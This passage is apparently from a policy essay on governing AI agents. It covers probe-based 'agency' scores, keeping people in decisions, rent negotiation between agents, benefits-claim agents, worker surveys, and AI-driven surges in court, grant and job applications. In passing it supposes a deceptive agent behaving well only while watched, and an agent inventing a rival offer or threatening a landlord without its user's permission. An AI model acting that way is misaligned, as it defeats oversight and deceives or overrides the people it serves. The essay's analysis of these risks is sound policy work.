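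If these "agency sliders" worked, regulators could require tests before release and set different limits for different industries. Insurers could charge more for agents with high scores, which would help with the problem of developers who can't pay for the harm they cause. Governments could ban building agents above a certain level of agency. Boddy and Joseph think a test based on a model's internal numbers would be harder to fool than one based on its behaviour, since a deceptive agent might behave well only while someone is watching.

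However, they report no experiments and acknowledge that the method still needs testing. A probe may not find one direction that captures persistence, because persistence is a pattern over many steps, whereas a chatbot can estimate someone's age from a single message.

The unit of measurement is another difficulty. One unit on Boddy and Joseph's scale is one standard deviation, a measure of spread, of the probe's scores on a set of test scenarios. If one model's scores vary a lot and another's hardly vary, a push of one unit may change their behaviour by very different amounts. Boddy and Joseph expect their calibration to make the settings mean the same across models, but a legal limit would need evidence that it does.

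Much of an agent's persistence also comes from the software around the model. A developer could take a model that gives up easily and write a short program that restarts it every hour with an instruction to try again. The agent would then keep calling plumbers all night, even though the model would still score low on the probe.

There is also no obvious way to combine the three scores into one ceiling. Boddy and Joseph suggest that agents in critical infrastructure should have low rigidity and independence but high persistence, because they need to be reliable. An agent that gives up halfway through restarting a pump may be more dangerous than one that finishes. A single ceiling could forbid the combination Boddy and Joseph recommend.

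Agency scores aren't yet good enough for a legal ceiling. Speed limits save lives even though speed is a crude measure of danger, but 30 miles an hour is the same in every car and the police can check it from the roadside. Agency scores may not be comparable between models, and measuring them with a probe requires access to the inside of the model. For now, anyone who wants to limit autonomy should limit things that are visible from outside, such as how long an agent may run, how much it may spend and how many actions it may take before a person has to approve the next one. Meanwhile, regulators could collect probe scores alongside accident records and test whether the scores predict accidents.

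### Keep people deciding

The economist Daron Acemoglu, writing in Gulf Times, argues that making decisions is valuable in itself, whereas the other two defaults treat a decision mainly as a means to a good result. He contrasts AI that advises people with autonomous AI that acts for them. He accepts that people often decide on impulse and with poor information, and thinks good advice would help. But he says people learn and gain a sense of purpose by making choices and thinking about what happened. He also worries that an industry devoted to autonomous agents would automate many more jobs, leaving little hope of widely shared prosperity.

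Someone looking for her first flat may discover that she minds traffic noise much more than a small kitchen. Shahidi and colleagues think an agent could help with such discoveries, for instance by noticing that a buyer keeps favouring houses with large windows near parks. This favours using agents as advisers, because an agent can notice the pattern only while the buyer is still choosing.

The argument is much weaker for routine decisions. People make hundreds of decisions a day, as Acemoglu himself says, and comparing the tariffs of four energy suppliers doesn't help anyone flourish. Advice also leaves the user to act on it. Someone who works two jobs may know she should switch supplier and still not get round to it, so an adviser would help the busiest people least.

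Acemoglu's argument about bargaining doesn't depend on what people learn. Most people will compromise to some extent, partly to protect their reputation and partly because they lack the nerve or the wish to refuse. A developer can train an agent never to give way. If only some people have such agents, those people will take most of the gains from each deal. If everyone has one, he expects bargaining to resemble the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. An adviser might recommend the same hard line, but the person being advised could still give way.

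Developers could train agents to compromise instead. But customers may prefer the agent that gets them a better price, and they don't have to consider what happens when everyone else buys one.

### What the defaults disagree about

Much of the disagreement is about whether the victim of an agent's mistake can trace it and get compensation. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, there is a bank record and someone who knows she has lost money, so permitting the use and relying on liability may work well. Kolt would make liability workable in more cases by having agents carry identifiers and keep logs. But logs don't help the 40,000 customers who each lose a minute to a mistaken email, because none of them will sue over a minute. Those cases need limits set in advance, even if everyone knows who sent the email.

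Compensation is also a poor substitute for some of the things people lose. If an agent deletes a family's only recordings of a dead parent, a court can award them money but can't bring the recordings back. The case for making an agent wait for a person's approval is stronger when money would do less to repair the loss.

Delay also counts differently under each default. In the benefits example, a year's wait would cost claimants more than twenty times the expected cost of the mistake, so anyone who wants to keep the agent out should have to show that the risk is much bigger than it seems. Suppose instead that a hospital wants an agent to delete old scans that nobody needs, which would save £2,000 a month in storage. Waiting six months to test it would cost £12,000, but a scan deleted by mistake may be irreplaceable, so the hospital should have to show that the agent deletes the right files.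 Waiting is only worthwhile if somebody uses the time to test the agent.

It also makes sense to ask for evidence from whoever can get it most easily, often the developer. Kolt notes that outsiders know little about how the leading companies design and test their systems. A regulator can permit a use and still require the developer to hand over its records of failures, so that the people who suffer the harm don't also have to investigate it.

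### An agent that negotiates a tenant's rent

Suppose a tenant pays £1,000 a month and her landlord wants £1,100 for the next year. Similar flats cost £1,050. Moving would cost her £900, or £75 a month over the year, so on money alone she should be willing to pay up to £1,125 to stay. If she leaves, the landlord will lose £1,500 in fees and empty weeks, or £125 a month, before letting the flat to someone else for £1,050. He should therefore accept anything above £925. Any rent between £925 and £1,125 is better for both of them than her moving out, which would waste £2,400 in total.

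Each side has an agent, which may be flexible or unyielding. Suppose the monthly rent comes out as follows.

| | Landlord's agent is flexible | Landlord's agent is unyielding |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant's agent is flexible | £1,025 | £1,100 |
| Tenant's agent is unyielding | £950 | No deal, and she moves |

Against a flexible opponent, an unyielding agent saves the tenant £75 a month, or £900 over the year. Against an unyielding one, it costs her £300, because she has to move when she would have been £25 a month better off paying £1,100. If *q* is the chance that the landlord's agent is unyielding, she does better with an unyielding agent when

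900 × (1 − *q*) > 300 × *q*,

which is true whenever *q* is below three quarters. The landlord faces the same sums.

If three quarters of the agents on each side are unyielding, neither type does better than the other, and 56% of negotiations fail. But that balance is unstable, and if nearly all landlords get unyielding agents first, tenants do best with flexible ones and pay £1,100. These outcomes fit both of Acemoglu's fears, that many deals collapse and that one side gets most of the gain. The figures are based on the assumptions that neither agent can tell which type it is facing and that the two sides never deal with each other again. A landlord and tenant who expect to discuss boiler repairs later may be more accommodating.

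Under the first default, the agent may negotiate and sign. This would help the tenant a good deal, since Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to start rental negotiations many months early and run several at once. If her agent invented a rival offer and the landlord lost money by believing it, he would know whom to sue. But refusing to compromise isn't normally a legal wrong, so liability doesn't cover the £2,400 they waste when the negotiation fails. And if the agent threatened, without her permission, that she would leave, and the landlord took it at its word, she would have to sue the developer over a £900 move.

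A limit on autonomy might not affect this use. The agent doesn't need to write code, so Mitchell and colleagues' objection to full autonomy doesn't apply to it. A regulator could limit its persistence, perhaps by making it stop after two refusals, but the limit would have to cover both sides. If it applied only to tenants' agents, landlords could keep unyielding ones and get £1,100 every time.

With an adviser, the tenant would see the rents of similar flats, the cost of moving and a draft reply, and then negotiate herself. If the landlord refused to go lower than £1,100, she could accept that and avoid a pointless move. She might also realise that she would pay £1,200 to keep her son near his school, which she hadn't thought to tell the agent. But if she hates confrontation, she may agree to £1,100 immediately when the landlord would have accepted £1,025, and pay £900 more over the year.

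A mixture seems best here. The agent can look for other flats and exchange provisional offers within a range the tenant sets, because she can still withdraw those offers. It should need her approval before it threatens to leave or agrees a final rent, since a threat could lose her the flat and an agreement commits her for a year. The landlord's agent should need his approval at the same points. A trial comparing agents with tenants who negotiate for themselves could show whether this is too cautious. If tenants with agents pay no more and their negotiations break down no more often, a tenant could reasonably let her agent accept any rent below a figure she has chosen.

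## Uses to encourage, and how to encourage them

A regulator can let agents settle rents by doing nothing. Encouraging the practice would mean paying for subscriptions, building a special channel or running a campaign, and that money has other uses. So a use that does well on the six questions should get support only if people who would gain from it aren't doing it, or if part of the gain goes to others. Price comparison websites, for example, earn commission when customers switch supplier, so a ministry needn't pay for switching that the websites will bring about anyway.

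### Claims and forms

Helping people claim benefits is the use with the strongest case. Ghelani, Godoy and Hession (2025), in *Missing Out 2025*, estimate that £24.1 billion in income-related benefits and discounted household bills will go unclaimed in Great Britain in 2025/26. The average is £3,428 for each of about seven million households, according to The Independent's *Unclaimed benefits reach new high with households missing out on £24 billion*. Policy in Practice, which published the estimate, makes a benefits calculator and so has an interest in a large figure. But official statistics on a narrower set of benefits show that 2.6 million households missed out on £12.7 billion in 2025, according to Polish Express' *3 miliony rodzin traci 4700 funtów, które im przysługują. Ujawnia DWP*. Most of that was in Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes,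 and its equivalents.

An agent could find benefits that some families don't know exist. BBC News' *Seven million households missing out on benefits and support* describes a woman in London who heard about attendance allowance on the radio and persuaded her mother to apply on behalf of her father, who was in poor health. The couple qualified for £110 a week. At that rate, a family that has never heard of the allowance misses out on £5,720 a year.

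Other people know about a benefit but can't manage the form. An agent could help a blind man whose screen reader can't interpret the website, or a woman too depressed to open her post. However, The Independent's *Millions of vulnerable people missing out on benefits, Martin Lewis’ charity warns* reports research by a British charity that found online calculators insufficient for people with mental health problems in 86% of cases. The researchers think a welfare adviser would serve those people better. An agent can do more than a calculator because it can also complete the application, but the finding is a good reason to give agents to advisers as well as claimants.

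Riverside County in California is trying out an agent that searches databases and benefit portals and fills in applications for caseworkers to review, complete and submit, according to Nava's *Form-Filling Assistant*. Nava, one of the two organisations that built the tool, describes the form as the most time-consuming part of a claim. Caseworkers' early feedback is positive, according to Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* (2026), but a count of the extra families who received money would be better evidence. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper about queues for American food assistance, cites a randomised trial which found that accurate chatbots could help caseworkers answer factual questions.

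The office should track what share of the extra claims it approves, and stop promoting agents if it rejects most of them. Valid claims also differ in value. *Identifying Inattention and Active Choice in Incomplete Social Assistance Takeup* (2025) compares two ways to raise participation in WIC, an American nutrition programme for mothers and young children. One brought in more people, largely by getting their attention, so an office that counted only new claims would have chosen it. The other produced much more welfare per dollar of public spending, because the people it brought in valued the programme more.

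Help with forms also stops being worth encouraging if the office uses it as a reason to close its counter. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, point out that people with few alternatives are likely to rely most on agents, so a bad agent or an interruption in service will hurt them most.

### Switching, checking and repairing

Switching energy supplier helps the household that switches and can help those that stay, because suppliers who may lose customers have a reason to cut prices. If each switch costs suppliers £30 in administration, a switch that saves a household £200 is probably worth supporting, but an agent that switches every month to save £5 adds £30 in costs each time, which customers will eventually pay. An agent that earns commission from suppliers also deserves less support, since it may not look for the cheapest supplier.

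Using agents for routine office work, such as moving meetings or sorting files, mainly benefits workers and their employers. Employers already have a reason to pay for this, so state support would add little. An employer should stop encouraging it when nobody would notice a mistake until it was too late to undo.

Using agents to check other people's work deserves more attention than it gets. Suppose an accounts office receives 1,000 invoices, of which ten are wrong. An agent catches nine of these but also flags 5% of the correct ones, about 50. A clerk who spends five minutes on each flagged invoice needs about five hours, whereas reading all 1,000 would take her 83 hours. The false alarms do little harm because they go to someone who asked for them. If the agent instead accused all 59 suppliers of overcharging, about 50 honest firms would have to defend themselves.

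Using AI agents to repair software is worth encouraging when people other than the owner depend on the software. An owner who is the only user already has enough reason to repair it. But if a flaw in a booking program exposes the records of patients at 200 clinics, those patients gain most from the repair, and they can't inspect the code or pay for the work. Support should stop where repairs arrive faster than anyone can test them, since a bad repair would reach all 200 clinics. It should cover only systems the owner controls, since probing strangers' systems should stay rare.

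### What workers want agents to do

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of which tasks workers would hand over to AI. It used tasks from a US Department of Labor database that people do on a computer at least once a month. Between January and May 2025, 1,500 workers rated 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Each worker first talked about their job and AI in a short recorded interview. For each task they knew, they then considered whether they enjoyed it and whether they feared for their job, before rating how much of it they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). In addition, 52 AI specialists judged how well existing systems could do each task.

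Workers' average rating of how much they wanted automation was above 3 ("moderately") for 46.1% of the tasks. Their enthusiasm was fairly mild, since only about 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more. In arts, design and media, workers were positive about just 17.1% of tasks. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work.

Shao and colleagues combined the two sets of ratings into four zones.

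| | Workers want it automated | Workers don't want it automated |
|---|---|---|
| **Systems can do it** | "Green light" | "Red light" |
| **Systems can't do it yet** | Research opportunity | Low priority |

To see where investment was going, they had a language model match start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks. Of the matches, 41.0% were to tasks in the two zones where workers didn't want automation. The average number of companies per task didn't differ significantly between the zones, so investors seem to have taken little account of workers' wishes. The method counts companies instead of money, so a huge start-up counts no more than a tiny one.

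The specialists judged the systems of early 2025. Agents have improved a lot since then, so some tasks have presumably moved from "research opportunity" to "green light", and others from "low priority" to "red light". An employer should ask workers about the "low priority" tasks before buying anything, because agents may now be able to do work that people want to keep.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) is a later survey that covers life outside work. Between April and July 2026, 289 American adults each rated nine of 45 scenarios on a scale from 0 (the AI does none of the task) to 4 (all of it). Travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37, but mental health and emotional support averaged only 1.51. Just 15% of answers were for complete automation. One person wanted an agent to find appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming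 any appointment". All the respondents had used AI before and 62% felt positive about it, so the general public may be more reluctant.

These surveys asked only the people who would use the agent. About a quarter of the answers on communication favoured complete automation, the highest share for any type of task, but somebody else has to read the result. People's desire to delegate a task is a reason to encourage it only if the other questions also have good answers.

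Boredom can also mislead workers about how much human oversight a task needs. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) had 202 American workers rate how pointless 171 tasks felt. The more pointless a task felt, the more its workers wanted AI to do it and the less human involvement they thought it needed. But processing loan applications was among the tasks that scored as pointless, and it surely matters to the applicants. Ghia and colleagues accept that such tasks may serve compliance or accountability. A clerk's boredom is a good reason to give her an agent, but people should still check the loans.

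### Does more activity mean more value?

People can want an agent and use it heavily without producing much more that others value. Software is a good place to test this because GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, records each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the site. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next.

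Developers who had adopted every kind of AI tool, including agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more finished versions.

Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weights, shows how severe this is. If *A* is the amount of code, *H* is human effort and *Y* is finished output, then

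1/*Y*³ = ½ × (1/*A*³ + 1/*H*³).

When *A* and *H* are both 1, so is *Y*. Raising *A* to 2.8, the measured increase in commits, raises *Y* by only 24%. Even unlimited code would raise *Y* by 26% at most unless people also put in more effort.

New apps became more common in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. A growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The data don't show whether these apps are bad or people haven't found them yet.

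The tools are still useful. A 30% rise in releases is considerable, and the study leaves out most software that companies write for themselves. Fixing a flaw can also prevent a theft without increasing downloads. But the study's results suggest that support should go to whichever stage is slowing the work. For programmers this may be review, which is another reason to encourage agents that check work. A benefits office that gives agents to claimants may also need more assessors, and it should judge the scheme by correct payments.

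### Ways to encourage a use, and their weaknesses

The simplest method is to build an interface for agents. An agent that has to click through pages designed for people may misread one. With an agent interface, a benefits office could accept the same answers in a fixed format, reject impossible dates at once and return a receipt. It would also know which claims came through agents. However, the interface would be just as convenient for someone filing 5,000 bogus claims. Whoever controls an interface can also decide which agents may use it, and Sharp and colleagues see this as a source of power for platforms and banks. If an office designs its service around agents, people without one may get worse treatment, so it also has to keep a good way for them to file claims.

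The state can also provide an agent or subsidise one, since many people wouldn't pay much themselves. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, the median amount people would pay to automate a task was $5 a month, and about 30% of answers were zero. But a subsidy also goes to people who would have managed without it. If an office spends £60 a year on each of 50,000 claimants, and 15,000 of them would never have claimed otherwise, it pays £200 for each new claimant. That is good value if the benefit is worth £1,500, but not if it is worth £150. Working through advisers may reach a higher proportion of people who need the help.

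Some of this support comes from technology companies. Google provided $1.5 million for the Riverside project, according to Route Fifty's *How an AI agent can help caseworkers maintain the ‘human relationship’* (2025), and Code for America, a nonprofit, is building tools for food assistance caseworkers with the AI developer Anthropic. Gifts let an office try something it couldn't otherwise afford, but they can also leave it dependent on a product whose price it doesn't control.

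A legal safe harbour protects people from a penalty if they follow certain steps. It could encourage software repair, because a firm may avoid looking for flaws if finding one makes the firm easier to sue. The law could exempt a firm from fines if it finds a flaw in its own program, reports it and repairs it within 30 days. However, firms may take only the required steps, even after those steps are out of date. If the safe harbour also blocked claims for compensation, people harmed by a flaw, such as patients whose records leaked, would have to bear their own losses.

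Regulators can run test environments, where a developer tries an agent on invented records or a few volunteers under supervision. These are useful for finding common mistakes but much less so for rare ones. An agent that handles 300 cases without a serious error could still have an error rate of 1%, because an agent with that rate would have about a one in twenty chance of passing the same test. With 50,000 users, a 1% error rate would mean 500 serious errors. A small test also can't show whether a service will cope when everyone uses the agent, so the regulator should expand access in stages and reassess at each stage.

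Public purchasing gives developers a reason to build agents for people who can't pay. A council buying agents for its advice centres can insist on a record of every action, a ban on commissions and the right to move its data to a competitor. But if the council pays per form, the supplier will focus on completing forms, whether or not the claims succeed. Paying per approved claim is better, although the supplier may then neglect complicated cases.

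### When some people have better agents

All these methods can widen gaps between people. Sharp and colleagues distinguish three sources of what they call agentic inequality: whether someone can get an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. Giving every citizen a free agent would deal with the first, but a company could still use a better model or run a thousand agents at once. Users also differ in skill, so some might get better results than others even with equal access.

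Differences in the quality of people's agents matter more when people are competing. If two widows are each entitled to the same pension supplement, neither loses anything if the other has a better agent. Both just need an agent good enough to get the claim right. The same is broadly true of writing help. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions* argues that the rich have always been able to hire people to polish their letters and job applications, so it is good that everyone else now has help too. It objects to lobbyists using the same technology to pass off many letters as the views of separate citizens.

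In a negotiation, a better agent can take money from the other side. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that weaker agents predictably do worse when they bargain with stronger ones. It also notes that agents could reduce an existing inequality, the power of online platforms over their users. So holding agents back wouldn't leave everybody equal.

When some customers use agents to bargain, the others can end up paying more. Suppose a phone company has 1,000 customers who each pay £30 a month, and 300 of them get agents that bargain the price down to £24. The company loses £1,800 a month. If it can recover this from the other 700, they will pay about £32.57 each. But if 900 customers had agents, it would have to charge the remaining 100 an extra £54 each a month, and most of them would leave. A campaign to encourage these agents may therefore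 hurt people without them if it reaches only the most confident third of customers, but can protect them if it reaches nearly everybody.

One proposal for narrowing the gap is to certify agents so that they bargain only with others of similar ability, but a landlord with a strong agent has no reason to switch to a weaker one. Another is a public agent that meets a minimum standard. Sharp and colleagues discuss the view that justice may require this because people need a capable agent to pursue almost any goal. They warn that a single government supplier could weaken competition and lock users in, but leave open whether subsidising private agents would work better. Subsidies that people can use with any approved supplier would reduce the risk of lock-in, but someone would have to keep testing whether the approved agents were good enough.

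Sometimes it would be cheaper to remove the contest, for example by having a regulator require the phone company to charge all its customers the same price. The company might well go back to charging £30, in which case the 300 customers with agents would lose their discount and the other 700 would no longer pay for it.

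## What happens to institutions that receive cheap requests

A phone company can change its prices when agents start bargaining with it, but a court or a benefits office usually has to answer whatever people send. It therefore needs to know what kinds of requests make up a surge before it decides whether to make submitting them harder again. The best evidence so far comes from public services, American federal courts, research funders and a website for freelancers. Most of it is about people who had AI write something and then sent it themselves.

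### Surges in public services

Schmitz and colleagues define agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains the service receiving them. They count ordinary chatbots as agents. In 87% of their 84 cases, the surge came from text that takes little effort to produce.

The search for these cases began with a language model, which listed 2,288 government services in 12 countries where flooding might be happening. A model then searched for evidence on nearly all of them, and a person made the final decision on each. A case had to meet three conditions: AI could plausibly have made it easier to send requests to the service, there was evidence of a matching change in demand, and the public body itself or a reputable outside source attributed the change to AI. Fewer than one in twenty candidates met all three, and the public attribution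 requirement excluded the most. The 84 cases that qualified came from 11 jurisdictions, and in 58 of these cases officials themselves attributed the change to AI.

In 60% of the cases the service received more requests, and in 90% the requests became longer or more complex. Half the cases showed both changes, so in about 40% the requests became longer or more complex without a recorded rise in their number. An office that tracks only how many requests it receives would miss those cases. Some submissions to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. However, officials can recognise AI more easily in a long letter than in a short online form, so the 90% may partly reflect which cases they noticed.

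The three conditions keep out rumours, but the cases that meet them can't be used to estimate how common flooding is or how much of it AI caused. An official who blames AI may be wrong, and a service where nobody mentions AI can't qualify. Only 25 cases have figures for volume over time, and some surges began before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The 84 services identified, out of 2,288, may not be the only ones with a problem, because many of the others may have said nothing in public.

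The worst-hit services handled requests that were worth a lot to the claimant if successful, or that officials were legally obliged to process. They had few formal limits on how much anyone could send, and the difficulty of applying had kept numbers down. Examples include objections to property valuations in the Netherlands and civil claims in Britain and South Korea. Caseloads at some German social courts rose by 55% in 2025, which the courts largely attribute to AI. Claimants there now challenge refusals more often because doing so has become easy, though there is no evidence that their chances of winning have improved.

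Even so, the strain has been moderate. Schmitz and colleagues found overworked staff, requests for more money and calls to relax the duty to respond, but less disruption than earlier mass comment campaigns caused. Governments responded in 56% of the cases, usually with small steps such as guidance on using AI. An institution that notices a surge will therefore often have time to examine the extra requests before restricting anyone.

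### People without lawyers in American courts

Court records are more informative than most services' figures because they include the type of case and how it ended. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since the 2005 fiscal year, excluding those brought by prisoners. People represented themselves in about 11% of cases for most of that period, but in 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490.

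Plaintiffs account for the increase. The number of cases in which only the plaintiff had no lawyer roughly doubled, while the number in which only the defendant had none fell slightly. Growth was concentrated in areas such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where much of the work of starting a case is writing a clear account of what happened, and there was essentially none in patent infringement or securities fraud. One would expect this pattern if writing had become easier but expertise was still as hard to get as before.

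Shah and Levy also measured the paperwork these cases generate. Each motion, response or order adds an entry to the court's record, called the docket. They counted how many entries self-represented cases produced per court in their first 180 days. From late 2022 to mid-2025 as a whole, the count was 64% above its earlier average. In the second quarter of 2025 alone, it was 158% above that average.

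Much of the 158% increase comes from a rise in the number of cases. Entries per case rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, so the number of cases per court must have risen by about 87% (2.58 ÷ 1.38 = 1.87). Entries per case also rose by 23% in cases with lawyers, so self-represented people aren't the only ones sending courts more to read. Cases took no longer to finish than before, so courts have kept up so far, although the records don't show whether judges now spend less time on each document.

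The extra cases also seem to be about as good as the old ones. Before AI, roughly 2,000 self-represented cases a quarter ended within 180 days. Judges dismissed about 1,200 of them, and the parties settled about 390. In the second quarter of 2025, more than 4,000 ended that quickly, including over 2,500 dismissals and over 900 settlements. These figures imply that about 65% of the additional cases were dismissed and about a quarter settled, compared with 60% and a fifth before. If AI had mainly encouraged people to bring hopeless claims, the dismissal rate should have risen much more. Cases that last longer than six months could still turn out differently.

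*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) is less encouraging about what these plaintiffs gain. In 2.8 million federal filings, the share with a self-represented plaintiff rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release to 16.94% after it. The 16.94% almost matches Shah and Levy's figure, but this is partly coincidence, because theirs covers a single year and Cohen-Sasson's averages nearly three. The share was still rising at the end of that period, and reached 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025.

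Cohen-Sasson then scored the text of 12,842 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, for signs of AI: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored highly, so a flag doesn't prove that anyone used AI. The flagged complaints cited more law, with a median of 6.01 citations per thousand words against 4.40 in the others. Yet courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged cases and 53.6% of the rest. Plaintiffs won about 6% of the judgments in flagged cases and 8% in the others, but the flagged group had only 47 judgments, far too few to show a difference.

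Part of the gap in dismissals may come from timing. The comparison covers only cases that have ended, and flagged complaints became more common each year, so they tend to be newer. New cases that have already ended are those that ended fast, often because a judge dismissed them. The flagged complaints also came more often from people who hadn't appeared in the sample before (79.4% against 70.2%), and beginners might do worse with or without AI.

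Cohen-Sasson concludes that AI has widened access to drafting without widening access to remedies to the same degree. But if more people sue and the same proportion win, the number of winners still rises. The growth in filings has also included poor plaintiffs. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, but filings grew so much that the number with waivers must have risen by about 30%.

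### Does the increase show wider access?

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy's data may show that people who couldn't get into court before now can, and are perhaps doing better there. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, outright losses fell from 19% to 13% and settlements rose from 20% to 23%. The response objects to describing these people as a burden when they are using the only help they can afford.

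It also questions whether AI caused the increase, and suggests household debt and the retreat of federal enforcement as other explanations. Debt fits the data poorly, because people who fall behind on their bills usually end up in court as defendants, and the number of defendants without lawyers fell. Weaker enforcement could explain part of the jump in 2025, since people may have to sue over abuses that an agency would once have pursued. But the self-represented share had already risen from 11.4% to 14.5% in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, before the change of administration.

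Georgetown also criticizes the software that Shah and Levy used to detect AI writing. The software flagged 1% of a sample of federal complaints from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Such software can mistake the writing of non-native English speakers for AI, and the evidence of its accuracy didn't include legal documents. However, it flagged only one of 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, so false alarms probably explain little of the rise. Georgetown describes the sample as filings by people without lawyers, but it included cases with and without lawyers and leaned towards those with them. The sample shows that AI writing has reached the courts, but not how many self-represented people use it.

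Neither study proves that AI caused the surge, and both say so. Still, the timing, the types of case and the text are all consistent with AI being the cause, and no other explanation fits as well.

The earlier advice to make bulk filing expensive and leave single claims alone would do little for federal courts, because repeat filers seem to account for only a small part of the increase in cases, according to Shah and Levy's preliminary analysis. A price high enough to reverse the increase would therefore fall mainly on people who sue once, and about a quarter of the additional cases that end quickly end in a settlement. The case for more staff and faster screening is better than the case for a higher price. The answer may differ in state courts, where a handful of companies file most of the predatory debt cases, according to Georgetown.

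### Research grants

Unlike lawsuits, where one plaintiff's victory doesn't stop another from winning, grant applications compete for a fixed budget. A research funder with money for 100 projects will fund 100 whether it receives 1,000 applications or 1,570. That 57% increase is the average across 12 funders between 2022 and 2025, according to a Research on Research Institute analysis reported in Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). Applications for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships rose by 142%.

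With 100 awards, the chance of success would fall from 10% to 6.4%. Applicants would write, and reviewers would read, 570 more proposals for the same amount of funded research. The first round of screening has also become less useful, because the share of applications below the quality threshold fell from 20% in 2018 to 5% in 2025. If those rates applied to the example, reviewers would choose among about 1,490 acceptable proposals instead of 800. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who wrote the analysis, can't say how far AI is responsible, but they expect reviewers to end up making largely arbitrary choices.

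Fewer weak applications could mean that researchers have better ideas or only that they have better help with writing. A study of American grants offers some evidence. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) reports that Northwestern University researchers examined 5,700 confidential proposals and 131,000 awards from the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Proposals that relied heavily on AI resembled recently funded projects more closely. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026), apparently an earlier version of the study, explains how the researchers measured this. Software converts each abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers calculate the abstract's average distance from every grant the same agency funded the year before.

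NIH proposals that made heavy use of AI were more likely to be funded and led to more publications, though not more of the most cited ones. NSF grants showed neither link. These are only correlations, and a proposal that resembles recently funded ones may still be good. But if the NIH pattern is causal, each applicant has a reason to use AI even though the agency ends up with a narrower choice of ideas, so funders can't rely on applicants to limit their use.

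Rees and Wilsdon want funders to give less weight to the proposal and more to the applicant's previous work. That may disadvantage young researchers, who have less previous work to show.

### Cover letters and hiring

Something similar has already happened on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs such as building a website. In April 2023 the site introduced a button that writes a cover letter for a particular job. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans could use it, and employers couldn't see who had. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) compares how closely the keywords in workers' letters matched the job description before and after the launch, for 3,853 workers with access and 14,395 without it. Access to the button improved the match by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using it improved the match by an estimated 1.31, a very large change.

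Cui and colleagues then looked at how employers responded to 5.8 million bids. After the launch, the link between a well-matched letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%. It also weakened for letters written without the button, so workers who still wrote their own lost some of the benefit. Employers gave more weight to a worker's record on the site, which favours established workers over newcomers. The link between that record and replies grew by 22%. These are before-and-after comparisons, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 only a month before the button appeared, so the button may not account for all of these changes. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages over the five months after the launch.

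In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) followed coding jobs on the same site for longer. The average job attracted 28.9 applications before ChatGPT and 62.7 afterwards, even though the site limits how many bids each member can make in a month. The letters also grew longer, and their combined length per job rose from about 2,600 words to 6,900. The share of jobs that employers filled was only 3% lower.

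Galdin and Silbert estimated how losing informative letters affects hiring by building a model of the market from the earlier data and removing the letters from it. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Nobody has observed this happening, and the simulation assumes letters are completely useless, which is more extreme than reality. The overall economic loss was only about 1%, and employers gained slightly because lower wages more than offset the weaker hires. Able workers lost the most, and they have little say in how the site takes applications.

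Before ChatGPT, the letters were informative even though workers spent an average of only a minute and a half reading the job description and writing a reply. To get that information back, an employer needs something that able workers can do more easily than others, such as a short paid test. A fee would reduce the number of applications, but it would help identify good workers only if those workers were more willing than others to pay it.

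These studies give some support to the earlier verdict that job applications should cost more, since employers receive many more of them and learn less from each. But the studies come from one website for small jobs, where employers can see a worker's past ratings, and a shop hiring a school leaver has no such record to check.

### Telling need, low-value volume and abuse apart

Signs of AI in the text of requests don't show whether a surge in them is welcome. Most of the cases Schmitz and colleagues collected involve ordinary people acting in good faith. In Brazil, however, some people have used AI-generated medical certificates to claim disability benefit, and a few organised campaigns in the United States have challenged voters' registrations in bulk. Schneier on Security makes a similar distinction in hiring between a job seeker who polishes a CV with AI and one who lies about experience.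 The following signs are more informative.

| What to check | Unmet need | Low-value volume | Abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sends the extra requests | Many people who never applied before | Mostly the same people, each applying more often | A few senders, or one organiser using many names |
| What a full check finds | A fair share of the extra requests are sound | Few are sound, or most are sound but compete for a fixed number of places | False documents, invented facts or copied claims |
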